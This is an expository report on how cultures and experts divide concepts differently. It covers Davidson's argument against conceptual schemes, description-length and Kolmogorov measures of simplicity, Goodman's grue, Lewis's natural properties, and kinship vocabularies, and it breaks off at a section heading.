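# Variation in human conceptual schemes across cultures and expertise

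## Conceptual schemes and the extension of concepts to new cases

People from different cultures, and people with different training, often sort the same things into different categories. Botanists, for example, class balsa as a hardwood because it comes from a flowering tree, even though the wood is soft enough for a carpenter to dent with a thumbnail. Anthropologists, psychologists and linguists have measured such differences for more than half a century, and philosophers have argued over how to interpret them. The differences also have practical consequences, because people eventually have to decide whether a word applies to something that no earlier use has covered, and those whose concepts differ may decide differently.

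A *concept* is a mental representation that a person uses to group things, recognize them and draw inferences about them. A *category* is the set of things that a concept groups together. The *extension* of a word or concept is everything it applies to, including cases nobody has encountered yet, so the extension of "dog" includes dogs not yet born. A *conceptual scheme* is the system of concepts that a person or group uses to divide up the world as a whole or a single domain, such as plants or relatives.

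The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) describes the view that concepts are mental representations as the default position in cognitive science, and it presents two rivals. Some philosophers hold that a concept is an ability, so that having the concept of a cat means being able to tell cats from other things and draw certain inferences about them. Others hold that concepts are abstract objects, the meanings of words, which would exist even if no one ever grasped them. Most of the evidence about human variation comes from psychologists and linguists who observe what people do, and it can be interpreted in much the same way whether concepts are mental representations or abilities.

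### Words, groups and inferences

Research on concepts long focused largely on categorization. Solomon, Medin and Lynch (1999), in *Concepts Do More Than Categorize*, objected that categorization is only one of several functions of concepts. The objection matters for any comparison between groups of people, because their vocabulary, how they sort things, and the inferences they draw can vary independently.

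French has two common words for what English calls a "river", *fleuve* for one that runs to the sea and *rivière* for one that runs into another river. English speakers lack this pair of words but can still sort rivers the same way using a map. People can also agree on what a word covers and still group those things differently. A forager and a scientist who studies fungi may agree that all twenty specimens on a table are mushrooms. If asked to group them, the forager may sort by what is safe to eat and the scientist by descent.

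A missing word is weak evidence of a missing concept, and agreement in a sorting task does not show that people will reason alike about what they have sorted. Suppose two people sort a set of mushrooms in the same way and then learn that one species has a rot. One expects the rot to spread to that species' closest relatives, while the other expects it in whatever grows under the same trees. Psychologists call this kind of reasoning *category-based induction*, which means inferring that a property of some members of a category holds for others.

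### One set of past uses, many extensions

Imagine a village where every "mip" so far has been a clay drinking cup with a handle. The only other containers in the village are wooden storage tubs without handles, which nobody calls mips. Then a trader arrives with a glass tumbler that is good for drinking but has no handle. Is it a mip?

The villagers' past uses do not settle what "mip" means. It could mean a clay container, a container with a handle, or a container for drinking, and these readings are equivalent for every object the village has ever seen. The three yes-or-no features make eight possible kinds of container, and past uses have settled only two of them, the cups and the tubs. Each of the other six could fall inside or outside the extension, so 2⁶, or 64, extensions fit the past uses.

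A common proposal is to choose the simplest of them. Philosophers call this Occam's razor, and much of machine learning has a built-in preference for simple rules. In the village, it rules out most of the 64, including "clay things, and also glass things with handles". But the three one-feature readings are equally simple, so choosing among them requires something else, such as a view about which features are basic. Simplicity itself depends on the terms used to write the definitions. A villager may find it obvious that a cup is for drinking, while a camera registers the cup's color and shape but not its purpose.

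The simplest rule that fits a set of examples can be plainly wrong. Arbital, an online encyclopedia with many articles on AI safety, retells an old machine learning fable in which engineers train a neural network to spot tanks hidden in a forest. All the photographs with tanks were taken on sunny days and all those without on cloudy days, so the network learns to tell bright pictures from dim ones, since brightness is by far the simplest concept that fits the photographs.

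Asking users for more labels near the boundary would not help. The network would show them pictures of middling brightness, they would see no tanks, and the network would learn to apply "tank" only to very sunny pictures. Arbital suggests that a system should detect when more than one fairly simple concept fits its examples, and ask its users which one they meant. This seems sensible, but it mostly shifts the difficulty to how the system ranks concepts by simplicity, because it can ask only about those it counts as fairly simple. If "tank" ranks far down the list, the system may never ask about it.

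### Model splintering and concept extrapolation

The villagers' trouble began when a new object arrived, and technological change can cause the same kind of trouble on a larger scale. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a short primer co-written by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong, uses death as an example. Before the 20th century, people could define death as the stopping of the heart, because a stopped heart, permanent unresponsiveness and the decay of the brain occurred together, and the heart was the easiest to check. Then surgeons learned to stop a heart and have the patient up and about the next day. A police AI that still used the old definition would arrest heart transplant surgeons.

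Franklin and colleagues call this *model splintering*. The features that a concept grouped together no longer occur together, and the label no longer fits well. The remedy, which they call *concept extrapolation*, is to extend the concept to the new situation while preserving as much of its meaning as possible. For death, this meant a shift to "brain death", and they expect another shift if doctors ever learn to rebuild brains.

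They also make the much stronger claim that all human concepts outside mathematics refer to bundles of correlated features. This contradicts the classical theory of concepts, on which a concept has a definition, such as "unmarried man" for "bachelor". The definition settles every new case as long as the terms in it clearly apply or clearly don't. If most concepts worked that way, there would be far less splintering. But the classical theory has been heavily criticized for decades, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, and "death" certainly does not fit it.

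In the formal version of the idea, whether a concept has splintered depends on what counts as simple. A model consists of some features, the range of situations in which the model is valid, and probabilities that link some features to others. A richer model adds features or covers more situations. A concept from the old model splinters if it has no natural counterpart in the richer one, or if it has several natural counterparts that give different answers. "Natural" roughly means simple to define. Without that condition, every concept would splinter whenever the model was enriched, because one can always construct a counterpart such as "clay containers, except the third one on the left".

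For AI, it matters whose sense of simplicity is used to extend a concept to new cases. Franklin and colleagues describe an image classifier that learns from pictures of wolves on snow and foxes on grass. It may well learn to tell white from green, which is the simplest difference between the two sets of pictures but not the one a person would have in mind. They also cite a real medical program that seemed to detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, but was in fact detecting chest drains, the tubes that doctors put in to treat it. The primer recommends that an AI system reason about the concepts in its task in a way that a human being would find appropriate. It does not specify which human being, so the advice is only as definite as people's agreement about what is appropriate.

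### Davidson's argument against radically different schemes

The American philosopher Donald Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, gave the best-known argument that people cannot disagree very deeply. He was arguing against conceptual relativism, which holds that different people organize experience by different schemes, that it may be impossible to translate from one scheme to another, and that what counts as real depends on the scheme. Relativists often talk of different points of view. Davidson found this metaphor paradoxical, because points of view differ only if they can be plotted on a common map, and relativists deny that there is one.

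His first premise is that people with different schemes have different languages. Speakers of different languages can still share a scheme if each language can be translated into the other. So a scheme is a set of intertranslatable languages, and a difference in schemes would have to involve a failure of translation. The failure could be total, with no significant range of sentences translatable, or partial.

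Total failure of translation makes sense only if we can recognize a language without being able to translate it. Davidson questions whether a chain of translations would let us do this. If Plutonian translates into Saturnian and Saturnian into English, but Plutonian does not translate into English, how would we know that the Saturnian was translating? The more usual answer is that a language, translatable or not, stands in a special relation to the world or to experience. Davidson finds two accounts of this relation in the literature: a language *organizes* reality, or it *fits* reality.

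Only a group of things can be organized. Organizing a closet means arranging the shirts and shoes in it, and someone told to organize the closet itself but not its contents would be bewildered. A language that organizes the world must therefore already pick out particular things in it. If it organizes experience, it must pick out events such as stubbing a toe or losing a button. Either way, Davidson says, it is a language very like our own.

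As for fitting, a theory that fits all possible evidence is a true theory. An alien scheme would then be one that is largely true but not translatable. This helps only if we understand truth independently of translation, and Davidson thinks we do not. He appeals to the logician Alfred Tarski's test for theories of truth, which requires a theory to yield, for every sentence *s* of the language in question, a statement of the form "*s* is true if and only if *p*". For English, *p* is the sentence itself: "Snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white. For any other language, *p* is a translation of the sentence into English. Davidson thinks this test captures our best grasp of truth, and it makes essential use of translation.

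He has a separate argument for the remaining case, partial failure. An interpreter who starts from nothing can find out, at most, which sentences a speaker holds true. But what a speaker holds true depends on both what the words mean and what the speaker believes, and the interpreter knows neither. Suppose a friend watches a ketch sail past and calls it a handsome yawl. (Both boats have two masts, but they differ in where the smaller mast stands.) The friend may have misjudged the mast's position. If the friend's eyesight is good and the view is clear, the friend more likely uses the word "yawl" differently.

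We can make such guesses only against a background of agreement, so an interpreter has to begin by assuming that the speaker is right about most things, which philosophers call the principle of charity. The interpreter can then attribute any remaining disagreement to different beliefs or to different concepts, and no evidence decides between the two. Davidson concludes that we could never be in a position to judge that other people's concepts were radically different from ours. He adds that it would be just as wrong to say that all humanity shares one scheme, because that claim is intelligible only if we can also make sense of schemes differing.

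### The modest sense of a conceptual scheme

Davidson's argument rules out less than the paper's title suggests. He grants that one language may have simple predicates with no match in another, and writes that "we can be clear about breakdowns in translation when they are local enough". We can identify these gaps because other translations succeed.

Alex Byrne (2023), in *Soames on Quine and Davidson*, thinks the verdict on total failure of translation is not obvious. Following the philosopher Scott Soames, he points out that Tarski's test requires translation into the language the theorist of truth is using, which need not be English. He offers Davidson a better argument, about evidence. On this argument, we could find out that a Saturnian sentence was true only by translating it, so we could never identify a sentence as both meaningful and untranslatable. Byrne admits that the argument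 is too sketchy to convince, since there may be other ways to confirm that a sentence can't be translated.

Byrne is much firmer about partial failure, and he offers a counterexample. Suppose we remove the vocabulary of color, or of set theory, from English and call what is left Mini-English. There could surely be people who spoke only Mini-English and lacked the concepts to understand the rest of English. Their scheme would be a part of ours. If a philosopher among them repeated the argument from charity, she would wrongly conclude that no scheme could extend partly beyond her own, when the English scheme does. Byrne concedes that it takes more work to show that some scheme could extend beyond ours as ours extends beyond Mini-English. Comparisons between human groups don't need that further step, because they require only that one group can have concepts that another lacks.

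Wang (2009), in *On Davidson's Refutation of Conceptual Schemes and Conceptual Relativism*, attacks the first premise instead, arguing that a scheme is not a language. Nobody, Wang argues, seriously thinks that all speakers of Chinese have one scheme and all speakers of English another. This seems right, and it matters for the study of expertise, because a botanist and a carpenter may share a native language and still classify trees differently.

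Wang goes on to defend a stronger claim. A doctor of traditional Chinese medicine says that an excess of yin in the spleen causes a painful spleen. On Wang's account, a Western physician cannot see what would make this true or false, so she does not think it false, and the two do not disagree. This describes well how such conversations can go. But Wang explains the Chinese doctor's claim in English well enough for a reader to follow the example. Davidson had already raised this objection to the linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf, who used English to convey a Hopi metaphysics that supposedly could not be matched with English.

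Some of the thinkers Davidson attacked later made weaker claims. W. V. Quine, whose talk of conceptual schemes was a main target, replied that he would be content to speak of a language "awkward or baffling to translate" instead of a very alien scheme, as Wang reports. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn had written of scientists on either side of a revolution as living in different worlds. By the time of *Kuhn's Changing Concept of Incommensurability* (1993), he claimed only localized failures of translation between subsets of terms in two theories. A defender of Davidson can fairly say that Davidson never meant to refute differences of this size, which an outsider can explain with some effort.

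So both sides can accept a modest sense of "conceptual scheme", and this report uses the term only in that sense from here on. Two schemes differ when they divide a domain differently, in ways that a patient outsider can describe against a background of shared language and belief. Part of Davidson's argument still applies to schemes in this sense. If someone groups a bat with birds, the grouping alone does not show whether they have an unusual concept of a bird or the usual concept and a mistaken belief about bats. An experimenter has to ask more questions to find out, and sometimes there may be no sharp answer.

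### Two questions about human concepts

If people can differ in this modest way, the instruction "choose the simplest extension, as a human would" may not be definite. It is definite only if people share one standard of simplicity, which is an empirical question. If people of every language and training rank the possible meanings of "mip" in roughly the same order, there is a human standard, and one can measure how far an AI system departs from it. If the rankings differ from group to group, a system that looks alien to one group may be close to another.

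Knowing which extension of a concept is simplest would not settle whose concepts the extension should follow. Even if everyone agreed that brightness was the simplest difference between the photographs, it would still not be the difference the engineers wanted. Disagreement between groups also doesn't make every extension equally good. There may be good reasons to follow physicians about death, even if there aren't good reasons to follow them about something else.

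Universalists hold that human conceptual schemes are variations on a common plan, because people have much the same senses and limits of memory, and live in the same world, whose regularities lead them to group things in similar ways. Their favorite example is living things, because some researchers maintain that people in every society recognize a basic level of kinds such as oak and robin. Universalists need to claim only that the differences between schemes are small compared with what the schemes have in common, not that all schemes are identical.

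Relativists expect language, upbringing and work to shape schemes much more deeply, so that groupings which feel natural to a community partly reflect local habit. Whorf thought that observers with sufficiently different languages would form different pictures of the universe from the same physical evidence, but a relativist need not go that far. Medin and Atran, in *The Native Mind*, found that results from the "standard populations" of psychology, people in industrialized societies, often fail to generalize to humanity as a whole. If so, much of what textbooks say about human concepts may apply mainly to these populations, which were the easiest to recruit from.

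Universalist and relativist views of concepts can be partly combined. Someone could be a universalist about color and a relativist about kinship, or could hold that people everywhere sort birds into much the same groups but reason about those groups quite differently. *Perspectives on culture and concepts* (2015), a review of cross-cultural research, concludes that concepts interact with language, knowledge and belief in ways that complicate any general verdict that they are universal or variable.

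## Why simplicity depends on the language of description

To apply Occam's razor to "mip", the villagers need a way to measure how simple each reading is. The usual measure is *description length*, the length of the shortest definition of a category in some description language. A description language has *primitives*, the features and operations it uses without defining them, and rules for combining them into longer formulas. Some psychologists hold that the mind stores concepts as such formulas, in what they call a language of thought.

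Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik (2026), in *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals*, illustrate the measure with words such as "every". "Every student passed" is true when the set of students lies inside the set of people who passed, which logicians write as A ⊆ B. One could also write the same condition as A \ B = ∅, meaning that no students remain once we take away everyone who passed. The first formula is shorter, so its length counts as the complexity of "every". The method also scores families of related words. In a description language whose features include whether the speaker knows who the person is, English "someone" takes one feature, while Russian *kto-libo*, roughly "anyone", takes five.

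Such scores depend on the list of primitives, which a researcher has to choose in advance or infer from the way people learn.

### Two learners with the same evidence

Suppose custom in the village requires clay vessels to have handles and forbids handles on vessels of any other material. The villagers call a vessel "proper" if it follows the custom. A trader points to a clay jug with a handle and calls it a "dax", then points to a clay bowl without a handle and shakes her head. Is a wooden bucket with a handle a dax? Is a wooden tub without a handle a dax?

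One learner is a visitor whose primitives are "clay" and "has a handle". Each mention of a feature counts as one symbol, and "and", "or" and "not" are not counted. The visitor needs one symbol to express "has a handle" but four to express "proper", because its shortest definition is "clay and has a handle, or not clay and does not have a handle".

The other learner grew up in the village and sees at once when a vessel is improper. Her primitives are "clay" and "proper". "Proper" therefore takes one symbol, while "has a handle" needs four, because she has to define it as "clay and proper, or not clay and not proper".

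Four extensions fit what the trader did:

| Possible extension of "dax" | Cost for the visitor | Cost for the villager |
|---|---|---|
| Everything with a handle | 1 | 4 |
| Clay things with a handle | 2 | 2 |
| Everything except clay things without a handle | 2 | 2 |
| Everything proper | 4 | 1 |

Both learners have the same evidence and choose the shortest definition that fits it. The visitor concludes that the bucket is a dax and the tub is not, while the villager concludes the opposite. They disagree about every vessel that isn't made of clay.

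The definitions don't require a learner to see whether a vessel has a handle before seeing whether it is proper. The visitor may protest that nobody can do otherwise, and that may well be true of human eyes, but other learners have other inputs. In Arbital's fable of the tanks, the network's primitives were the values of single pixels. Brightness is roughly the average of those values, so it has a very short definition in that language, while a definition of "tank" in terms of pixels would be enormous.

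How simple a category is depends on the language's logical operations as well as its features. Four yes-or-no features make sixteen kinds of object and therefore 2¹⁶, or 65,536, possible categories. *Cognitive Thermometers* (Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik, 2026) reports that Carcassi and Szymanik computed the shortest formula for each category in three languages, all of which can express every category. With nine logical operations, no category needed more than eight symbols. With only "not both", some needed sixteen, and with only "or" and "not", some needed thirty-five.

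Changing the primitives doesn't always change the result a researcher cares about. Denić and colleagues found that the indefinite pronouns of real languages, words like "someone" and "anyone", balance simplicity against usefulness better than most invented systems do. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik report that this general result held when the researchers added another operation to the description language. That is reassuring, but adding an operation is a much milder change than replacing "has a handle" with "proper".

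Carcassi and Szymanik used simulated learners to test whether psychologists could work out people's primitives by watching them learn. They could recover the learner's language in well under one percent of their simulated experiments, and only when the language had few operations, the learner strongly favored simplicity, and the experimental design was favorable. So even when a learner consistently prefers simpler explanations, its behavior may reveal little about the language in which it measures simplicity.

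### Kolmogorov complexity and the invariance theorem

Mathematicians have a reply to the worry that simplicity depends on language. In the 1960s Andrei Kolmogorov, Ray Solomonoff and Gregory Chaitin independently proposed using computer programs as descriptions. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of an object is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that outputs it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity, because a short program can print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity, because no program much shorter than the record will reproduce it. The measure also applies to categories, since one can write a category as a string of yeses and noes, one for each kind of thing in the domain.

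For a programming language L, the complexity of x is

K_L(x) = min { length of p : program p outputs x in L }.

The subscript is there because the length depends on the language. But some languages are *universal*, meaning that one can use them to write an interpreter for any other programming language. For these languages the dependence is limited, a result known as the invariance theorem. *Is Randomness "native" to Computer Science?* (Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff, 2004) proves it in a few lines.

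Let L and M be two universal languages, and take the shortest program for x in M. Now write an interpreter for M in L, and call its length c. If we put the interpreter in front of the program, we have a program in L that outputs x, and its length is c plus the length of the original. The shortest program for x in L may be shorter still, so

K_L(x) ≤ K_M(x) + c.

The interpreter is the same whatever x is, so c does not depend on x. The same argument works in the other direction with an interpreter for L written in M. If c is now the length of the longer interpreter, the two complexities never differ by more than c. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) uses LISP and Python as examples and adds that the constant may be large but is irrelevant for long enough strings.

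Something similar holds for prediction. Solomonoff imagined a predictor that considers a vast number of hypotheses, gives each a starting weight that depends on the language of description, and shifts weight toward those that predict well. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, derives a limit on how much harm a bad starting weight can do when each prediction is scored by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. Over the entire future, the predictor loses at most −log *w* more than someone who believed a particular hypothesis from the start, where *w* is the starting weight it gave that hypothesis. With logarithms to base 2, a starting weight of 1/1024 adds at most ten bits of loss, which is negligible over a million predictions.

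### Why the constant matters for everyday concepts

The trader gave the two learners one example and one counterexample, which is closer to how people learn words than a million outcomes would be. With so little evidence, the constant can determine what each learner concludes.

Kolmogorov himself doubted, in a 1965 passage quoted by Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff, that anyone could single out one universal language without being arbitrary. He expected reasonable choices to give results that differed by hundreds of bits, and concluded that the complexity of the text of *War and Peace* was, for practical purposes, well defined. The novel runs to millions of bits even after compression, so a few hundred make no practical difference. However, four yes-or-no features give only sixteen possible objects, so one can specify any category in sixteen bits by recording whether each object belongs to it.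 If two languages may differ by hundreds of bits, the invariance theorem allows them to rank the 65,536 possible categories by simplicity in any order.

One can also design a language to make particular sequences simple or complex. Romano, Sigman and Figueira (2013), in *LT^2C^2*, point out that any sequence has the lowest possible complexity on some machine, because one can give that machine a single command that prints it. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) describes a universal machine, to which the invariance theorem also applies, that is built to produce runs of zeros very rarely. On that machine, a run of zeros counts as more complex than any other string of the same length.

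Two proposals for excluding these perverse-looking machines run into problems. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) describes the first, by Markus Müller, who imagined moving at random from one universal machine to another, with shorter translation programs making a move more likely. If this process settled into a stable pattern, the machines it visited most often would have a claim to be the natural ones, but no stable pattern exists. The second proposal is to admit only machines that have short translation programs to and from some reference machine, but then someone has to choose the reference machine.

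*The Relativity of Induction* (2020) proves that any description language taken as the default is the simplest by its own measure, and that for any finite amount of data, some choice of language can outweigh the data. *Language learning from positive evidence, reconsidered* (2013) relies on the invariance theorem for its mathematical results about learning from short descriptions, but concedes that the choice of representation is crucial for learning to be feasible in practice.

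People don't use a universal language to its full extent. The first forty binary digits of π, an example from Romano and colleagues, look like noise to almost everyone, although a simple rule generates them. Romano and colleagues designed a much weaker language, based on operations such as printing and repeating, and used it to analyze sequences of zeros and ones that people made up while trying to be random. A version of the language fitted to part of one person's output predicted the rest better than an average fit did. Romano and colleagues suspect that each person uses their own such language. The task is narrow, and stable personal habits in producing digits may reveal little about concepts such as "cup" or "death". Still, the result is a reason not to assume that all people compress things in the same way.

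### Grue and entrenchment

The dax puzzle is a version of one that the American philosopher Nelson Goodman made famous in the 1950s with his invented word *grue*. The definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties* uses a cutoff time, *t*. A green thing is grue if someone observes it before *t*, and a blue thing is grue if nobody does.

Let *t* be midnight tonight. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. The first emerald that miners dig up tomorrow will be green if all emeralds are green, and blue if all emeralds are grue. Everybody expects it to be green, but the evidence fits both generalizations equally well.

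The obvious objection to "grue" is that its definition refers to a time, while the definition of "green" does not. Goodman replied by introducing a second word, "bleen", for things that are blue and observed before *t* or green and not observed before *t*. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue and observed before *t*, or bleen and not observed before *t*", so for them it is the definition of "green" that refers to a time. The village example has the same structure. If we replace "clay" with "observed before midnight" and "has a handle" with "green", then "proper" becomes "grue".

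The symmetry between "green" and "grue" isn't perfect for humans. A person can tell that an emerald is green without knowing the date, but needs the date to tell that it is grue. This suggests that human senses fix some primitives in much the same way for most people, which gives universalists some support. That support is much weaker for features that people can't perceive directly. A botanist's "hardwood" and a shopper's "organic" both depend on facts about a thing's origin, much as "grue" depends on a date.

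Goodman's own answer was *entrenchment*, the extent to which people have used a word, or other words for the same things, to make predictions about new cases. "Green" has a long record of such use and "grue" has almost none, so we project "green" onto emeralds we haven't seen. French speakers who predict with *vert* also add to the entrenchment of "green", because the two words apply to much the same things.

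If entrenchment comes from past use, communities with different pasts may have different entrenched words. Botanists have for generations drawn inferences from whether a tree flowers, such as what pores its wood has, so "hardwood" in their sense is well entrenched among them. Furniture makers have drawn far more inferences from whether a board dents. When both groups meet wood from an unfamiliar tree, each will apply the word in the sense that has worked for it. On Goodman's theory, both are justified, and there is no neutral record of use that could settle a dispute between them. Goodman could reply that he was describing what makes our predictions reasonable by our own standards, and that nobody has anything better.

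*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) plays down the problem of grue, calling it a "small-n effect" that becomes less important as learning problems become more complicated. This is right for the same reason that the invariance theorem is right. But extending a word from a handful of examples is a small problem in this sense, so the effect should be largest there.

### How learning adds new primitives

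So far the two learners have had fixed languages, but people's languages grow. Suppose the visitor settles in the village, becomes a potter, and has to think all day about which vessels are proper. Spelling out the definition takes four symbols each time. If she stores it under a name, she needs four symbols once and one more for each use. Ten uses then take 14 symbols instead of 40, and the name saves symbols from the second use onward.

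Storing the category also shortens every description that uses it. "A proper vessel with a lid" used to take five symbols and now takes two, so she will notice and remember rules about such vessels that would have seemed too complicated when she arrived. Psychologists call storing a familiar combination as one unit *chunking*. For example, someone can remember the digits 1, 9, 4, 5 as a single date. Some program-learning systems do something similar. After solving a batch of problems, they look for pieces of code that recur in their solutions, add them to a library as new primitives, and use the enlarged library to work on harder problems.

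Speakers of Goodman's odd language could use the same trick. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* observes that they could define "green" and "blue" once, in terms of "grue" and "bleen", and then reuse the definitions. Starting with the wrong primitives would then add a fixed amount to the total length of their descriptions. Without the definitions, it might multiply the length of every hypothesis about color.

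Storing concepts this way doesn't quite lead everyone to the same ranking. Once the potter has stored "proper", it and "has a handle" take one symbol each, so they tie as answers to the question about the dax. How often she uses each of them may break the tie. Researchers often replace the count of symbols with probabilities, so that a common primitive gets a shorter code than a rare one, much as common letters do in Morse. If "proper" makes up half of the features she mentions and "has a handle" an eighth, their codes are one bit and three bits long. She then ranks "proper" as simpler, as the villager does, although she began with the visitor's primitives and still has them all.

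People can also disagree for a more ordinary reason, which is that they have seen different evidence. In an example from *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), Fred and Scott walk past houses numbered 1, 2 and 3. Fred expects 4 next. Scott has already seen that the next number is 5, so he gives more weight to the idea that the houses are numbered with primes (counting 1 as a prime), though he may still think it likelier that number 4 is missing for some reason. Fred and Scott would agree if Fred walked on a few steps, whereas the visitor and the villager could share all their evidence about the dax and still disagree until the trader pointed to something that wasn't made of clay.

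Learned primitives therefore give relativists a mechanism by which work and upbringing could change what seems simple, and evidence on trained people bears on how strong this effect is. Universalists can use the same mechanism. Categories are added to the library because they are useful. If the same categories are useful everywhere because animals and plants form much the same clusters everywhere, people who start from different primitives may build largely similar libraries.

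### Lewis's natural properties

The American philosopher David Lewis wanted a standard of simplicity that did not depend on any human language. He needed it because, in his theory, the laws of nature are the true statements that best combine simplicity with strength, meaning how much information they give about the world. *Accept No Substitutes* (Sider, 2025) recounts a problem that Lewis had to avoid. Suppose a predicate F applies to everything in any possible world exactly like ours, and to nothing in any other world. "Everything is F" is about as short as a sentence can be, yet it rules out every way the world might have been different. It would easily qualify as a law, and every truth would then follow from the laws of nature.

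Lewis's solution was to require every primitive predicate to stand for a *perfectly natural* property, one of the fundamental properties whose distribution makes the world the way it is. He thought it was the job of physics to discover these. Other properties are natural to a degree, depending on how simply they can be defined in terms of the fundamental ones. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Natural/Non-Natural Distinction*, Lewis grants that the "chains of definability" leading to cats, pencils and puddles are long, but says that those leading to utterly gerrymandered classes are far longer. On this view, "green" is more natural than "grue" even for people who grew up with "grue".

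The main objection is that we have no independent access to the natural properties. The philosophers Jonathan Cohen and Craig Callender illustrated it with the physicist Murray Gell-Mann, who organized many newly discovered particles using new properties such as fractional charge. Even if his scheme is the best possible systematization in those terms, they argue, nothing guarantees that fractional charge is one of Lewis's natural properties, so the best science might miss the laws.

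Sider replies that anyone who believes in an objective world must accept that the best available evidence can mislead. He also doubts that the story is coherent. If fractional charge has a reasonably short definition in terms of natural properties, Gell-Mann's theory passes Lewis's test once we substitute the definitions. Otherwise, "fractional charge" probably refers to nothing, like "phlogiston", the substance chemists once thought burning things gave off.

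This seems a good defense of the claim that a natural standard exists, but it gives much less help to someone who has to use the standard, as the history of jade shows. In the 19th century the mineralogist Alexis Damour discovered that "jade" covers two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which suggests that being jade is less natural than being turquoise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if good reasoning follows naturalness, people before Damour should have generalized more cautiously about jade than about turquoise, although nothing they had observed gave them reason to.

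Sider himself also worried in the 1990s that properties like greenness may have only infinitely long definitions in fundamental terms. "Grue" would too, so the two would tie in length. Urbaniak and Leuridan argue in *Challenging Lewis's challenge to the best system account of lawhood* (2018) that a theory of laws can cope with perverse vocabularies without appealing to natural properties.

*Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2026) discusses the philosopher John Norton's view that short descriptions are a good guide to the truth about a domain only if someone has chosen a language in which truths about that domain can be stated briefly. Choosing such a language requires background knowledge of the domain. On this view, a chemist's sense of simplicity may be reliable about minerals but useless about kinship.

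Even if we knew exactly how natural each property is by Lewis's standard, we would not know which ones people find simple. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's examples, being made entirely of carbon dioxide molecules is more natural than being a cappuccino. Yet most people learn to recognize a cappuccino much more easily.

### Three meanings of a human standard of simplicity

Someone who claims that there is a human standard of simplicity may mean that people share their primitives, that they share a preference for short descriptions, or that they rank categories in the same order. If people had the same primitives, agreed on how much each adds to a description's length, and always preferred the shorter description, they would also rank categories in the same order. Otherwise, one of the three claims can be true while another is false.

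The visitor and the villager both prefer short descriptions, and this preference leads them to opposite conclusions about the bucket and the tub. So experiments in which people learn rules with short definitions more easily do not, on their own, show that people share a common ranking. People could also share all their primitives and still disagree. A cautious learner with the visitor's primitives might choose the narrowest extension that fits over the one with the shortest description, and apply "dax" only to clay things with handles until somebody corrected her.

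People can rank categories by simplicity in the same way without sharing primitives. If one person's basic feature is "has a handle" and another's is "has no handle", every category is equally simple for both, because "not" adds nothing to the length of a description. The instruction "extend the concept as a human would" also requires a shared ranking, at least for the extensions in question. Researchers can look for a shared ranking directly, by comparing how easily different people learn the same categories, without first working out anyone's language of thought.

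In *Cognitive Thermometers*, Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik propose that meanings have roughly the same order of difficulty for all sufficiently general learners, human or artificial. Their main evidence comes from quantity words. Neural networks learned "at least 4" and "at most 3" faster than "at least 6 or at most 2", which, as far as linguists know, no language expresses with a simple word. Across a wide range of such meanings, the order of difficulty was largely the same for two very different kinds of network. This order was also considerably better than description length at predicting a property that simple quantity words seem to share across languages.

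They concede that the thesis is false without restrictions. A standard result in machine learning is that no learner is best at every task, so different learners will rank all the mathematically possible categories differently. The thesis can hold only for "sufficiently natural" ranges of meanings, and they consider identifying those ranges the central problem of their program.

The networks may also depend on the choice of primitives, because someone has to decide how to present the world to them. In an earlier experiment, Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik found that networks learned meanings like "not all" no more easily than meanings like "not only", although linguists have long held that simple quantity words never have meanings of the second kind. They acknowledge that this may be because the input for a sentence like "not all students passed" treated the students and those who passed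 alike, whereas people give the students a special role.

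## Kinship terms across languages

Kinship is one of the few domains in which researchers can compare every vocabulary against the same list of things to name. "Mother's elder sister" identifies a position on a family tree even if a language has no word for her alone, so researchers can list the positions and record which ones each language covers with a single word. They have used these records to test whether languages generally balance simplicity and usefulness well. If they do, that would give universalists some support.

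### How languages divide relatives

English "aunt" covers the sisters of both parents, whatever their ages. In northern Vietnamese, a father's younger sister is *cô* and a mother's younger sister is *dì*, while a father's younger brother is *chú* and a mother's younger brother is *cậu*. A parent's elder brother or sister is *bác*, though a speaker can add a word to show the person's sex. English makes more distinctions among some other relatives. In *On the Optimality of Kinship Naming*, Le, Lindeman and Alhama list a single Vietnamese word, *cháu*, for nieces, nephews, grandsons and granddaughters.

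Other languages group relatives in ways that English does not. In Lau Fijian, a woman and her brother call each other *weka*, which means a sibling of the opposite sex. Dutch uses *neef* for both a nephew and a male cousin. *Kinbank* (Passmore, Barth and colleagues, 2023) takes these examples from a database of the same name, which holds 210,903 terms from 1,229 languages.

The American anthropologist George Murdock sorted kinship systems into six types in 1949, mainly by their terms for cousins. *Kin Against Kin* (Passmore, Barth and colleagues, 2021) gives rules for several of these types. English belongs to a type that anthropologists call Eskimo, a name that some Inuit find offensive. Languages of this type distinguish parents from aunts and uncles, and siblings from cousins, but use the same words for relatives on the mother's and father's sides. In the Hawaiian type, people use one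 word for their mother and aunts and another for their father and uncles, and they call their cousins brothers and sisters.

In the Iroquois type, people call a father's brother "father" and a mother's sister "mother", but have separate words for a father's sister and a mother's brother. They likewise call the children of a father's brother or a mother's sister brothers and sisters, but use different words for the children of a father's sister or a mother's brother, whom anthropologists call cross-cousins.

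Some kinship systems use one word for relatives of different generations. *Kinship and Human Thought* (Levinson 2012) recounts how, in 1860, Lewis Henry Morgan, a pioneer of kinship studies, heard an Iowa man call a small boy "uncle". In Murdock's Omaha type, people call a mother's brother's son by the word for a mother's brother, so an uncle can be much younger than his nephew.

### Types, ancestry and marriage rules

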